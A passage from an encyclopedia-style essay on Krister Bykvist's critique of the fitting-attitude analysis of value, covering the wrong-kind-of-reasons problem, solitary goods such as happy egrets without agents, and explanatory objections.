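# Krister Bykvist's critique of the fitting-attitude analysis of value

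## Goodness as what it is fitting to favour, and the tests the definition must pass

The fitting-attitude (FA) analysis of value is the theory in moral philosophy that for something to be good is for it to be fitting to favour it. "Favour" stands for some positive attitude, such as desire, admiration or pleasure, and an attitude is fitting when its object merits it, as an admirable person merits admiration. Philosophers have held versions of the view since the nineteenth century, and it became popular again around 2000. In *No Good Fit*, published in the journal *Mind*, Krister Bykvist (2009) argued that the analysis fails because, whichever attitude "favour" stands for, the definition is either circular or gives wrong answers about what is good and how good it is.

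The analysis builds on a pattern in everyday value words. In two examples from Achs and Na'aman's *The Subtleties of Fit*, a joke is amusing if and only if it is fitting to be amused by it, and an act is regrettable if and only if it is fitting to regret it. An amusing joke merits amusement even if a dull audience doesn't laugh at it. The FA analysis extends this pattern to plain goodness, and most of its current defenders add that a thing is good because it is fitting to favour it. Some philosophers think this gets the explanation backwards, and that we should favour good things because they are good.

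### From Brentano to the buck-passers

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, suggest that Franz Brentano may have been the first to put the analysis forward. Olson notes in *Brentano's Metaethics* that the book in which he did so grew out of an 1889 lecture to the Vienna Law Society. "We call a thing good when the love relating to it is correct," Brentano wrote. By love he meant a higher way of taking pleasure in something, one that the person experiences as correct. He also held that one thing is better than another when it is correct to prefer it for its own sake. He warned against taking this to mean feeling more intensely about the better thing, which matters for how the analysis handles degrees of value.

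A. C. Ewing became the analysis's leading early defender with *The Definition of Good* (1947). He defined the good as the fitting object of a "pro attitude", a term he used to cover choice, desire, liking, pursuit, approval and admiration. "Fitting" itself sounds like a value word, and if it just meant "valuable", the definition would be useless, because a thing would be valuable when it is valuable to favour it. Ewing avoided this problem by treating fittingness as a kind of ought. It isn't the moral ought, because pleasure is good but it is far from obvious that anyone has a moral duty to favour it.

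In a conversation at Cornell in 1949, Wittgenstein complained that Ewing had combined three vague concepts: "Ewing makes a soft ball out of three pieces of mud." Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that it is still informative to learn that the three pieces fit together. That seems right, because we can learn from a definition how good, right and admiration are related even if all three concepts are somewhat vague.

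The view then received little attention for some decades, until T. M. Scanlon revived it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon's version uses reasons where Ewing used fittingness. It holds that to be valuable is to have other properties that give reasons to respond to the thing in certain ways. It is called the buck-passing account because it traces these reasons to those other properties rather than to goodness itself. For example, if a scientific discovery sheds light on the causes of cancer, that is a reason to applaud it, and the fact that the discovery is also good seems to add no further weight. Scanlon explains this by saying that its goodness simply consists in there being such reasons.

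One advantage of defining goodness this way is economy. A philosopher who treats value as basic, and explains fitting attitudes through it, needs one basic fact for what makes people admirable, another for what makes them lovable, another for what makes acts shameful, and so on. The FA theorist needs only a single relation, fittingness, and a list of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* discusses an equally economical rival, on which it is fitting to admire the admirable because admiring it is itself good. But it is also fitting to be bored by the boring, and it is hard to see what is good about being bored.

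The analysis also promises to explain why value calls for a response, since on this view to be good just is to merit favour. If goodness were instead a basic property, one could ask why its presence should make any demand on us. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First* (2016), caution that whatever is metaphysically puzzling about a basic property of goodness seems just as puzzling about fittingness. They think the analysis is more clearly useful for answering philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that things can be good to eat, or good for Alfred, but never just plain good. Thomson thought that someone who calls a thing plain good is probably "a philosopher making a joke". The FA analysis explains the phrase using ideas she accepted, namely that people value some things for their own sake and have reasons for doing so.

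### The formula and what it has to get right

The version that Bykvist tests, as Orsi, in *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* (2013), reports it, is this:

*p* is good if and only if it would be fitting to favour *p*, if one were to contemplate *p*.

Here *p* stands for a state of affairs, a way things are or might be, such as there being happy birds. Something can be good even if nobody has ever thought about it, so the last clause makes the formula about the response that would be fitting if someone did.

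The goodness in question is final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. A dental appointment, by contrast, is good only for what it leads to. Rabinowicz (2021), in *Value*, draws this contrast in terms of fitting attitudes. A thing has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for the sake of its effects. The distinction matters here because several of the odd cases in the literature involve attitudes with very useful effects.

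To work as a definition, the formula has to pass four tests.

1. The attitude must not presuppose value. If favouring something already involves judging it good, the definition uses the notion it sets out to explain.
2. Nothing worthless may count as good.
3. Nothing good may be left out.
4. The amounts must match: the better of two things must be the one it is fitting to favour more.

Most of the debate since 2000 has been about worthless things that slip in.

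### The demon and the saucer of mud

Roger Crisp supplied the standard example of the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem in a book review in 2000. An evil demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to prefer the mud. If being good consists in there being reasons to favour a thing, then the mud is good, which it plainly isn't. The reason is of the wrong kind because, however strong it is, it has no bearing on the mud's value.

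Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject the reply that the mud really does have value here, since favouring it saves you from pain. You can desire a thing that doesn't exist, so the saucer need not exist for the desire to save you from pain. If there were no saucer, you would not be in this predicament. And the reply could show at most that the mud has a kind of usefulness, when the question was about final value.

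They also show that the problem arises without the demon. Hedonists hold that only pleasure has final value, but many of them accept that people who pursue only pleasure end up with less of it. Such a hedonist has good reason to want knowledge or freedom for its own sake, while denying that either has final value. An FA analysis in terms of reasons therefore threatens to refute hedonism, and even if hedonism is false, a definition of "good" shouldn't be what refutes it.

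The natural repair is to count only object-given reasons towards value. Derek Parfit distinguished these reasons, which facts about the object of an attitude provide, from state-given reasons, which facts about having the attitude provide. A person's courage is an object-given reason to admire her. The demon's threat seems to be a state-given reason, since preferring the mud is what protects you, so it would not make the mud valuable.

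Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen have a simple way to undo the distinction between state-given and object-given reasons. If an attitude towards an object would have a property P, then the object has a matching property, P′, of being such that this attitude towards it would have P. Preferring the mud would spare you pain, so it is a fact about the mud that preferring it would spare you pain. Every state-given reason therefore has an object-given counterpart, and vice versa.

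P′ is often not a genuine property of the object, only a reflection of the attitude towards it. But in a revised version of the example, the demon demands that you admire him and will punish you if you don't. His disposition to punish is a real property of his, and it gives you a reason to admire him without making him admirable. Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, argues that the distinction between object-given and state-given reasons also fails to account for some reasons of the right kind against intending and believing. For example, if you will soon learn something that bears on a decision, you have a good reason to put off forming an intention. That reason concerns the state of intending, since the merits of the plan haven't changed.

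Parfit took a more radical view, which Allan Gibbard shares. They hold that the threat is no reason at all to prefer the mud, only a reason to *want* to prefer it, or to get yourself to prefer it, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. McHugh and Way compare an incentive to have a headache, which can give you reason to bring a headache on but can hardly be a reason *for* a headache. If this is right, the counterexamples disappear. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen don't share the intuition. They ask why good effects can't give us reasons for attitudes if they can give us reasons to act. McHugh and Way raise a different worry, which is more troublesome for buck-passers. Many buck-passers say that reasons are the basic normative notion, and that all one can say about a reason is that it counts in favour of something. The demon's threat does seem to count in favour of preferring the mud, and it is hard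 to see how so thin an account of reasons could rule it out.

### Going back to fittingness

In 2007, Sven Danielsson and Jonas Olson returned to Brentano for their answer. They distinguish reasons for *holding* an attitude from content reasons, which bear on whether the attitude is correct. For example, Pascal's wager offers infinite expected benefits for believing in God, which is perhaps a reason to hold the belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Gertken and Kiesewetter's *The right and the wrong kind of reasons* explains the proposal similarly for admiration. A person's generosity suggests that admiring her would be correct, while a demon's threats don't suggest that admiring the demon would be. The definition of value then uses only content reasons.

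McHugh and Way point out that for admiration to be correct is just for it to be fitting, and they propose to call it that. They take fittingness to be more basic than all other normative notions, and they explain both value and reasons in terms of it. Their account of reasons, which they develop in their later book *Getting Things Right*, starts from an analogy with logic. A valid argument preserves truth from premises to conclusion, and a belief is fitting when it is true. Good reasoning in general, they suggest, preserves the fittingness of the attitudes it starts from, and a reason for a response is a premise in good reasoning that leads from fitting attitudes to that response. On this view the saucer of mud isn't good, because it doesn't merit being preferred, however strong your reason to prefer it.

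In *Getting Attitudes Right* (2025), a critical notice of that book, Nathan Howard grants them this point. A threat can make favouring the saucer prudent, even rational, but it can't make it fitting, and Howard judges this solution much simpler than any that buck-passers have found. In one of their best attempts, Mark Schroeder proposes that the right kind of reasons are those that everyone engaged in an activity shares *because* they are engaged in it. Evidence is a reason for every believer, whereas a bribe is a reason only for the person who is offered it. McHugh and Way answer with the example of a god who exists necessarily and rewards all believers who believe in it. Every believer then has the incentive simply as a believer, yet it is not evidence that the god exists. Howard's main objection to the book concerns its treatment of our partiality to friends, where what it is fitting to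 prefer seems to differ from what is better.

This solution relies on a notion of fittingness that some philosophers question. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, among others, say they have no independent grasp of fittingness, and Gertken and Kiesewetter doubt that McHugh and Way's technical notion is the one we ordinarily express by "fitting". A critic can fairly object that the theory names the difference between the two kinds of reason without explaining it. Still, every theory takes something as basic, and most people can tell at once that the mud doesn't merit their preference. This repair handles the demon with less strain than the others on offer.

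None of this affects Bykvist's main argument. The dispute about demons is about the word "fitting" (or "reason") in the definition, whereas his argument is about the choice of attitude, which he notes in his abstract has been discussed much less than the wrong-reason objection. He also looks for things that are good although it isn't fitting to favour them, the reverse of Crisp's mud, which one has reason to favour although it isn't good. Hurtig (2018), in *The fitting attitudes analysis of value*, also attacks this step from value to fittingness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that such cases seem to be as much a problem for theories built on reasons as for theories built on fittingness. A defender who accepts everything McHugh and Way offer therefore still has to explain what favouring is.

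Bykvist argues that the definition is circular if favouring a thing means judging it good or experiencing it as good. If favouring is instead a non-evaluative attitude of one of the familiar kinds, such as bringing a thing about or taking pleasure in what one believes to be the case, then some good states of affairs are impossible or irrational to favour, and so never fitting to favour. The remaining option is feelings towards things one merely imagines. These raise a new version of the wrong-reason objection, because how strongly it is fitting to feel about something depends partly on how close one is to it, while its value does not.

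## Finding an attitude that does not presuppose value

The simplest proposal is that to favour something is to judge it good. A thing is then good if and only if it is fitting to judge it good. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain what goodness is, because only someone who already knows what goodness is can understand it. Similarly, nobody could learn what a triangle is by being told that a figure is a triangle if and only if it is correct to judge that it is a triangle. Some of the pro attitudes on Ewing's list come close to judging something good. Approving of a policy, for instance, seems to involve thinking that it is good, or at least good enough.

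Replacing the judgement with an experience doesn't obviously help. If favouring a landscape means having it strike one as good, the definition of "good" still contains the word "good". Bykvist calls circularity an old complaint, and the obvious answer is to pick an attitude that contains no thought or experience of value, such as pursuing something or being pleased by it.

### Happy egrets and nobody to favour them

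Bykvist's counterexamples to these non-evaluative attitudes are solitary goods, which are good states of affairs that include the absence of anyone who could favour them. For each attitude, he describes a state in which there are happy egrets but no beings who could have that attitude. Happy egrets are a good thing, and it is hard to see why the absence of people would change that.

Suppose that to favour something is to bring it about intentionally. For this version of the analysis, Orsi reports the case of there being happy egrets but no past, present or future agents, where an agent is any being that can bring things about intentionally. Anyone who brought this state about would be an agent, so the state would not obtain. Even if the last woman on earth left the marshes in perfect order and then died, there would have been an agent in the past. Bringing the state about is therefore logically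 impossible, and Bykvist concludes that it can't be fitting.

A defender might appeal instead to attitudes that don't require the state to obtain, such as pursuing it or being disposed to choose it. People can pursue things they never get and be disposed to choose things nobody ever offers them, so they can have these attitudes towards the agentless egrets. Bykvist objects that it can't be fitting to pursue, or to be disposed to choose, what no one can bring about. Desire fails for the same reason if desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about.

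Pleasure looks more promising, because people take pleasure in many things they can't influence, such as the weather. One kind of pleasure is truth-entailing, meaning that a person can take pleasure in the sun's shining only if the sun is shining. Bykvist's counterexample to an analysis based on this kind of pleasure is the state of affairs in which there are happy egrets but no one takes pleasure in anything. The egrets must be happy in some simpler way, perhaps by feeling pleasantly warm, without taking pleasure in any state of affairs. If anyone took truth-entailing pleasure in the state Bykvist describes, someone would be taking pleasure in something, so the state would not obtain.

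Perhaps pleasure requires only belief. In Orsi's example, a person takes belief-entailing pleasure in having a warm bath if her pleasure requires her to believe that she is having one, whether or not she is. The problem case is now the state of there being happy egrets but no past, present or future believers. Anyone who believes that this state obtains makes the belief false by holding it. A confused person could perhaps still believe it and take pleasure in the state. But Bykvist argues that pleasure based on such a self-undermining belief is irrational, and that an irrational way of favouring something can't be fitting.

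| What favouring is | Happy egrets, but no... | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing about | agents, ever | Success would put an agent in the world |
| Pursuing, or being disposed to choose | agents, ever | The aim is one that no one can achieve |
| Truth-entailing pleasure | one who takes pleasure in anything | The pleasure would prevent its object from obtaining |
| Belief-entailing pleasure | believers, ever | The belief would make itself false |

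Favouring a state cannot be defined as being such that one would take pleasure in it if it obtained. Suppose the state is that there are happy egrets and no one who takes pleasure in anything. If that state obtained, no one would take pleasure in it, so the conditional is false of everybody. Imagining a hidden spectator who enjoys the scene does not help, because adding a spectator makes it a different state.

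### From "impossible" to "not fitting"

These arguments assume that a response can't be fitting if no one could have it, or if no one could have it rationally. The first assumption resembles the principle that "ought" implies "can". A defender could reject it and say that the egrets merit a response that nobody is able to give. That would save the definition but make it less appealing, because the analysis was supposed to explain why value calls for a response from us. That explanation seems rather weak if no possible being could make some of these responses.

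The step from "irrational" to "not fitting" is easier to resist. McHugh and Way's solution to the demon problem depends on distinguishing fittingness from other ways in which an attitude can be reasonable, so a defender of the analysis may ask why irrationality should make an attitude unfitting. Suppose a father carelessly believes that his daughter has passed an exam, and is delighted. His mistake seems to lie in his belief, since passing the exam is a good thing to be delighted about. The defender could say the same of someone who enjoys the thought that there are egrets and no believers. Bykvist could answer that the daughter might have passed, whereas the belief about the egrets cannot be both held and true. That difference is real, but it is less clear that it makes the pleasure unmerited, so the last of the four faults in the table is the least secure.

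### Some ways of keeping the familiar attitudes

A more popular reply is that the combination of happy egrets and no agents is good only because there being happy egrets is good. The absence of agents is neither good nor bad. So the defender could restrict the analysis to basic value, the value that a state does not derive from the value of its parts. Anyone can take pleasure in there being happy egrets.

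Bykvist calls this reply a radical revision of the analysis. The things we evaluate are often larger states of affairs, such as situations, outcomes, lives and perhaps whole possible worlds, and their value is unlikely to be basic. It would be odd to say that only the good parts of a good life merit favour, and not the life itself.

The defender can answer this by defining basic value through fitting attitudes and then saying that a whole is good when its basic goods outweigh its basic evils. That would cover outcomes and lives, but it works smoothly only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Many people think that a life that climbs from misery to joy is better than one with the same episodes in reverse. If they are right, the shape of the life has value that none of the episodes has. The defender would then have to count the shape as a basic good, and a critic could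 construct a solitary good from it, such as a flock whose fortunes steadily improve in a world without agents. The restriction therefore handles the simple egret cases, but it may not handle every similar case.

One could instead deny that the solitary states are good. It is hard to see a reason for this other than a wish to save the theory, at least for anyone who thinks animal happiness matters. It also leaves the difficulty in place because, as Bykvist points out, the analysis is meant to cover betterness as well as goodness, with the better thing being the one it is fitting to prefer. A world of happy egrets without agents is surely better than a world of tortured egrets without agents. If preferring one state to another means being disposed to choose it, the analysis again involves a choice that no one could carry out.

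Wishing does better than most of the attitudes considered so far. People can wish that they had never been born, or that a battle two centuries ago had gone the other way, without believing that what they wish for is so or that anyone could bring it about. Someone can therefore wish, without contradiction, for a world with egrets but no believers. But people don't usually wish for what they know they already have. A woman who knows that her brother is in good health is glad of it but doesn't wish for it, even though his health is a good thing. A definition in terms of wishing would therefore cover goods that are out of reach but exclude many that people know they already have.

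This suggests using several attitudes at once, with wishing for absent goods and gladness for present ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar proposal, on which the good is what it is fitting to *value*, and valuing may consist in various responses, including being glad that something is so and respecting it. But a critic can construct a single state with happy egrets and no agents, no believers and no one who takes pleasure in anything. That state is a counterexample whichever attitude in the table is used, so a list of attitudes helps only if one of them could have dealt with the state alone. A defender would also have to say what the attitudes on the list have in common. If they are all ways of regarding a thing as good, the definition is circular again.

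### Evaluative attitudes without the circle

It may have been a mistake to reject evaluative attitudes so quickly. In *Value, Reality and Desire* (2005), Graham Oddie claims that "desires are experiences of value" (quoted in Chappell's 2007 review of the same title). Oddie is a robust realist about value, who holds that values affect us causally and that we can come to know about them through these effects. On his view, to desire something is for it to appear good. An appearance requires neither truth nor belief, since a stick half under water appears bent even to someone who knows it is straight. A world of egrets without believers can therefore appear good to someone who knows that the actual world isn't like that.

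This handles solitary goods well, but it puts goodness back into the attitude. If to desire a thing is for it to appear good, then "the good is what it is fitting to desire" means that the good is what fittingly appears good. This need not be a defect for Oddie, since, as Orsi notes, Bykvist himself acknowledges that Oddie doesn't try to reduce goodness to fitting responses. A realist can accept the formula as a truth about how value and desire are related, but it can't be the definition that defenders of the fitting-attitude analysis wanted.

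Deonna and Teroni, in *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, give a more general reason why views of this type are circular. Many philosophers think that emotions are perceptions of value. On their view, to be amused by a joke is to be struck by its funniness. This doesn't require a concept of the funny, so even animals and small children can have emotions. But an analysis of value concepts has to use our *concept* of amusement, and on this view that concept involves the funny. Someone asked to describe what it is like to see a blue vase will describe the vase, its colour and its shape, because those are what the experience presents to her. In the same way, if amusement presents the funniness of a joke, then to think of amusement is to think of an experience of the funny. The analysis is therefore circular, though less directly than if the attitude were a judgement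 of value.

They also think an account can go too far in the other direction. Jesse Prinz treats emotions as feelings of bodily changes, such as a racing heart, which values set off. Such a feeling has no evaluative content, so the analysis avoids circularity. However, the feeling is about one's own body, and when a bear frightens us, the bear is dangerous, not our heartbeat. It makes little sense to ask whether the bear merits a felt heartbeat. So the attitude must be independent of the value concept but still close enough to value to help explain it.

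Deonna and Teroni propose that an emotion is a stance a person feels her body taking towards something outside it. In anger, for example, we feel ready for hostility, and in admiration we feel open to exploring a person further. Anger relates to offence roughly as belief relates to truth. A belief is correct if and only if it is true, but someone who believes that it is raining needn't think about truth. Likewise, anger is fitting if and only if its target is offensive, but the angry person needn't represent anything *as* offensive.

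The word "fitting" could make the analysis circular again if fitting anger just means anger at what is offensive. Deonna and Teroni give the example of someone reading on a park bench when a stranger sits down very close and starts a loud phone call. The reader's anger is fitting because it responds to the noise, the closeness, the interruption and the stranger's apparent failure to notice anyone else, all of which we can describe without the word "offensive". A critic will ask what these features have in common with a jostle in a crowd or a political scandal abroad, besides being offensive. Deonna and Teroni answer that they all merit the same kind of response, the hostility for which anger prepares us.

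I doubt that there is a decisive objection here, and the account is plausible for anger, shame and admiration. Plain goodness is harder to explain, because there is no one thing that we feel ready to do about good things in general. Deonna and Teroni only sketch an extension to "good" in their conclusion, where they suggest that our grasp of it may rest on our grasp of more specific ways of being good. The egrets also raise a special difficulty for this theory. If an emotion is a felt readiness to interact with its object, it is unclear what one could feel ready to do about a world that by definition contains no agents. Deonna and Teroni allow that the theory may have to count some activities of attention as stances, in order to cover sadness and aesthetic contemplation. Dwelling on the egrets with pleasure could then perhaps count as a stance, even if there is nothing further to do.

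In his Lund University doctoral thesis, *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin (2025) also rejects the idea that emotions are fitting when they represent value accurately. If fear is fitting because it correctly represents a bear as dangerous, then the danger explains why the fear is fitting. On the FA analysis, the fittingness of the fear explains the danger, so one can't accept both, and Pál-Wallin keeps the FA analysis. He also doubts that emotions represent value at all. Fear of a bear depends on some other mental state, such as seeing or remembering the bear, which can already present the bear as dangerous, so the fear doesn't seem to need to do so as well.

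This removes value from the content of the emotion, but the emotion may still presuppose value. Pál-Wallin suggests that we may feel an emotion *because* we have already apprehended its object as having some value. If all favouring worked like this, we would have to see a thing as good before we could favour it, so goodness would still come first. He adds that such an apprehension need not involve evaluative concepts, which softens the problem, but the perceptual theorists gave much the same reply. On his own view, emotions express what a person cares about, and whether an emotion is fitting depends partly on facts about that person. It is easy to see how this works for the sentimental value of an old watch, but harder to see how it could account for goodness that doesn't vary from one person to the next.

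Of these three views, Deonna and Teroni's comes closest to an attitude that is about value without presupposing it. Such an attitude must also apply to the solitary goods, so it can't require its object to be real or require anyone to believe that it is. Bykvist accepts that some attitudes meet this condition. In a passage that Orsi quotes, he suggests that "the emotional reactions involved in day-dreaming and reading fiction" may be what the defender needs, since in these cases we seem to respond to things that we know do not exist. A reader can grieve for Anna Karenina without believing that she ever existed. Similarly, one can be pleased by the thought of a marsh full of contented egrets, with nobody anywhere to see them or believe in them.

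## Favouring something from another possible world

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is the way they are. A world with happy egrets and no believers is possible, but it isn't ours. Orsi uses this idea to explain why imagination can succeed where belief fails. Anyone who believes that there are happy egrets and no believers believes this of the actual world, which contains at least that one believer. Someone who contemplates the same state only considers it as a possibility. Their existence in the actual world is compatible with there being no believers in the world they contemplate, so the thought doesn't undermine itself.

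Orsi concludes that it can be fitting to take what he calls contemplative pleasure in a state that could not exist alongside the person pleased by it. Bykvist assumes that when the pleasure rests on belief, the person and the state must at least be able to coexist, as he confirmed to Orsi in correspondence. Orsi finds this reasonable for belief and notes that Bykvist doesn't extend it to imagination. Ordinary fiction seldom raises the issue, because it is logically possible for Anna Karenina and her readers to exist in the same world. The egrets without believers are unusual because they could never share a world with anyone who is pleased about them.

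It is also hard to construct a new counterexample to this reply. For each of the earlier attitudes, a critic could describe a state with happy egrets and nobody who has that attitude. The corresponding state here has happy egrets and no past, present or future contemplators, and we can contemplate that state too. The formula Bykvist tests concerns only what it would be fitting to feel about a state if one contemplated it, and doesn't require the state to obtain at the same time.

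Orsi adds that Bykvist and his readers already respond in this way, since they regard the egrets as good when they consider the example. This shows less than Orsi needs, because regarding something as good is the kind of evaluative attitude that would make the definition circular. Still, people can easily be pleased by the thought of the egrets. Bykvist accepts this, but he objects to relying on such feelings because of the question of how strong they should be.

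### A death that nobody could mourn

Jonathan Dancy had raised a similar problem about badness in 2000. In his example, a person without friends or relatives dies suddenly, far from any help. Dancy suggests that this is bad even if nobody has a reason to grieve or to respond in any other way. Orsi grants for the sake of argument that no response is fitting for anyone in the dead person's world, because everyone there is too far away even to contemplate the death. But readers of the example do contemplate it, and it is fitting for them to feel displeasure.

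Dancy mentions another possible answer, that there are "potential" reasons to grieve, which people would have had if they had known. Orsi rejects it because a death that others know about is no longer solitary in the sense that matters, so the answer is about a different state of affairs. This objection is a little hasty, because a hiker who finds the body a year later could grieve for a death that was just as lonely as the one Dancy describes. The example is only a problem if it specifies that nobody ever finds out. If it does, Orsi's answer is the better one, because a reader's displeasure doesn't add a mourner to the dead person's world.

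### The truth that nobody ever thinks of

Hurtig accepts that this may be right about states that don't obtain. He then looks for a state that obtains in our own world but that none of us can have any attitude towards.

1. There is some important truth, p, towards which no one in the actual world ever has any attitude.
2. Let S be the state of affairs that p is the case and no one ever has any attitude towards p. S obtains, and it is bad for its own sake.
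3. No actual person can disfavour S, because p is part of S, and disfavouring S would require some attitude towards p.
4. No merely possible person can disfavour S's obtaining in our world, because she has no way to single out our world from the others in which S obtains.
5. If nobody can disfavour something, it can't be fitting to disfavour it. So S's obtaining here is bad although it isn't fitting to disfavour it.

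The truth might be a law of nature that no physicist ever discovers. Nobody can give a real example, since anyone who named such a truth would thereby have an attitude towards it, but such truths very likely exist. Hurtig thinks the argument leaves defenders of the analysis needing to explain how people in other worlds could respond to what is good or bad in this one, though he doesn't present it as a refutation.

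A defender of the FA analysis could deny that S is bad. It would be good if someone thought about p, but it doesn't follow that it is bad if no one does. Hurtig has two answers. First, if S is neither good nor bad, the FA analysis implies that it is fitting to be indifferent to it. Indifference isn't the same as having no attitude, since people are not indifferent to things they have never heard of. So nobody can be indifferent to S, for the same reason that nobody can disfavour it. Second, if it would be better for someone to think about p, it must be fitting to prefer that state to S, and no one can have this preference without an attitude towards S. Both answers seem to work. The second is particularly hard to avoid, because a defender can hardly deny that knowing an important truth is sometimes better than never having thought of it.

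Step 4 is more doubtful. We don't single out a particular world when we contemplate the egrets, so we might ask why a merely possible person must single out ours. Hurtig replies that the egret example isn't about any particular world, whereas his question is about the badness of S's obtaining in our world. A merely possible person can deplore the general fact that some truths worth believing are never believed, but that is a different state of affairs.

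However, S itself is less general than that fact but more general than S's obtaining in our world. S concerns the particular truth p, but Hurtig treats it as a state that can obtain in many worlds. Someone in a world where p is well known could contemplate S and be dismayed by it. Since Hurtig thinks S is bad wherever it obtains, a defender could treat its badness in our world as one instance of this. Hurtig would answer that S's obtaining here is still bad for its own sake, even if its badness derives from something more general.

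A merely possible person might also single out our world by describing it. Hurtig takes the difficulty from a debate about whether people in other worlds could know truths that are unknown in ours. The worry there is that no causal link connects one world with another. But we have no causal link to the egrets either, and we think about them by describing them. A description that fitted only our world would have to be enormously long, but perhaps some possible minds could grasp it.

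A defender can best reject the premise in step 5. Hurtig calls it "normativity implies can", a generalisation of the principle that "ought" implies "can". He doesn't argue for it at length, but relies on the thought that normative facts must be able to guide us, which they can do only if we are able to do what they require. This is persuasive for duties but less so for fittingness, which seems closer to the correctness of a belief. Some truths may be too long for any human mind to hold, yet a belief in one of them would still be correct.

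Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2020) make the related point in *Explaining value* that fittingness connects an object to a *type* of attitude, which may have no actual instances. They are answering a different objection, and their point doesn't go as far as a defender needs, because Hurtig's case concerns an attitude that nobody *could* have. But it is natural to go further and say that S can be the sort of thing that merits dismay even if nobody is in a position to feel it.

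As with the egrets, the result is a weaker explanation of why value calls for a response. This is easier to accept if the call is a recommendation rather than a strict demand, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe it. Buck-passers have more difficulty accepting it because they define value through reasons, and it is harder to make sense of a reason that nobody could respond to. But Mark Schroeder's example of a surprise party complicates the principle even for reasons, as Hurtig mentions in a note. A man who loves surprises has a reason to go home, where his friends are hiding, but he would lose the reason as soon as he learned of it.

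### Goods that favouring would destroy

In Bykvist's and Hurtig's cases, the absence of certain people or attitudes is part of the state of affairs. In another type of case, the good thing is simple but lasts only as long as nobody ever favours it. Such cases bear on the wider dispute over whether reasons, fittingness or value comes first. The FA analysis puts fittingness before value, but Reisner (2023) argues in *Against the 'First' Views* that none of the three comes first.

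Suppose a spell ensures that a hermit has peace of mind only if nobody in her world is ever pleased about it, even in imagination. As long as nobody is pleased, her peace is a good thing. The earlier reply, which restricted the analysis to basic value, doesn't help here, because her peace of mind is already the kind of simple good that reply relied on, with no irrelevant part to remove.

A defender of the analysis can treat the spell like the demon's threat. The spell gives everyone an excellent reason not to be pleased about the hermit's peace, but that reason doesn't affect whether her peace merits pleasure. So a defender who states the analysis in terms of fittingness can say that her peace merits pleasure, even though the pleasure would destroy it. A critic may reply that nothing can merit a response that would destroy it, and then the dispute is again about whether a fitting response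 must be possible.

Onlookers in other worlds could be pleased by the good without destroying it. But if the good is this hermit's peace in this world, they face the difficulty Hurtig raised about singling out our world. What it is fitting for them to favour may also depend on their own interests and attachments, not just on how good the thing is in the world where it happens.

### Whether the same facts explain value and fittingness

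All of these cases concern whether the good things are the same as the things it is fitting to favour. Orsi defended the analysis in 2013, but he and Andrés Garcia have since argued that even a perfect match wouldn't be enough to establish it. In *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value* (2021), they argue that if being good is, or reduces to, being fitting to favour, then whatever explains why it is fitting to favour a thing must also explain why the thing is good. They think that something can explain the first without explaining the second.

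A great painting, for example, merits admiration rather than anger. Its originality and beauty partly explain this, but we also have to say how admiration differs from anger, perhaps by mentioning that people tend to protect what they admire. Similarly, a glove fits a hand because of the shapes of both. But the badness of pain seems to be fully explained by what pain is like, and it would be strange to add facts about what aversion is like. So features of attitudes seem to help explain fittingness but not value.

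A defender could reply that features of the object alone make the attitude fitting in both cases, because whatever makes an attitude fitting must be a reason for it, and the nature of admiration is no reason to admire a painting. Orsi and Garcia answer that a fact can help to make an attitude fitting without being a reason for it. The fact that it is raining, for example, helps to make the belief that it is raining fitting, but a person's reasons for that belief are normally pieces of evidence, such as the noise on the roof.

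Another reply uses Dancy's notion of an enabler, a condition that allows other facts to make a thing good or funny but doesn't itself make it so. In his example, a joke wouldn't be funny if the person it mocks weren't present, but that person's presence isn't what makes it funny. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that the nature of admiration likewise enables a painting's qualities to make it admirable. Orsi and Garcia had anticipated this and objected that it commits the analysis to a particular view of what is valuable, when a definition should be neutral. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen respond that their claim is purely conceptual, because the nature of admiration determines what it is to be admirable, whatever turns out to be admirable. They seem to be right, since two critics who disagree about every painting in a gallery could both accept the claim.

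Plain goodness is the harder case, because the word "good" doesn't mention an attitude as "admirable" does. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen propose to treat it in the same way, so that a thing is good if and only if it is a fitting object of approval and, if applicable, of furthering, for its own sake. "If applicable" presumably means that we needn't further what no agent could bring about. Their proposal leaves open how to analyse approval, and Bykvist argues that no analysis of it will work.

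Attitudes may also seem irrelevant to the badness of pain for a simpler reason, which is that we take them for granted. Similarly, we say that arsenic is poisonous because of its chemistry, although a full explanation would also mention the bodies it harms. Orsi and Garcia deny that attitudes are in the background of value in this way, since the features of aversion seem to them altogether irrelevant to why pain is bad, but a defender of the analysis needn't share that intuition.

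In a second paper, *The New Explanatory Objection Against the Fitting Attitude Account of Value*, Orsi and Garcia (2022) argue that the appeal to enablers creates a new mismatch. On that account, the nature of admiration helps to *make* it fitting to admire the painting, but only *enables* the painting to be admirable. If being admirable and being fitting to admire were the same property, the same facts should play the same role in explaining both. A defender might retreat to the weaker claim, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person is lovable *in virtue of* its being fitting to love her, which would make the two facts distinct. Orsi and Garcia doubt that even facts related in this way could have such different explanations, but they leave it to defenders to show how this might work.

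Their final verdict is milder than their first paper's. They think the least objectionable repair is to treat the nature of the attitude as an enabler for both fittingness and value. They find this odd, because when a foot fits a shoe, neither has priority in explaining the fit, but they admit that intuitions about what explains fittingness are not very clear. They add that theories explaining fittingness through value face the same difficulty, and that there is even less reason for these theories to bring in attitudes. The main rival to the repaired analysis is then a view on which value and fittingness always go together but neither explains the other. On this view, Bykvist's formula is still true of goodness but does not define it.

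## Matching how strongly we should favour something to how good it is

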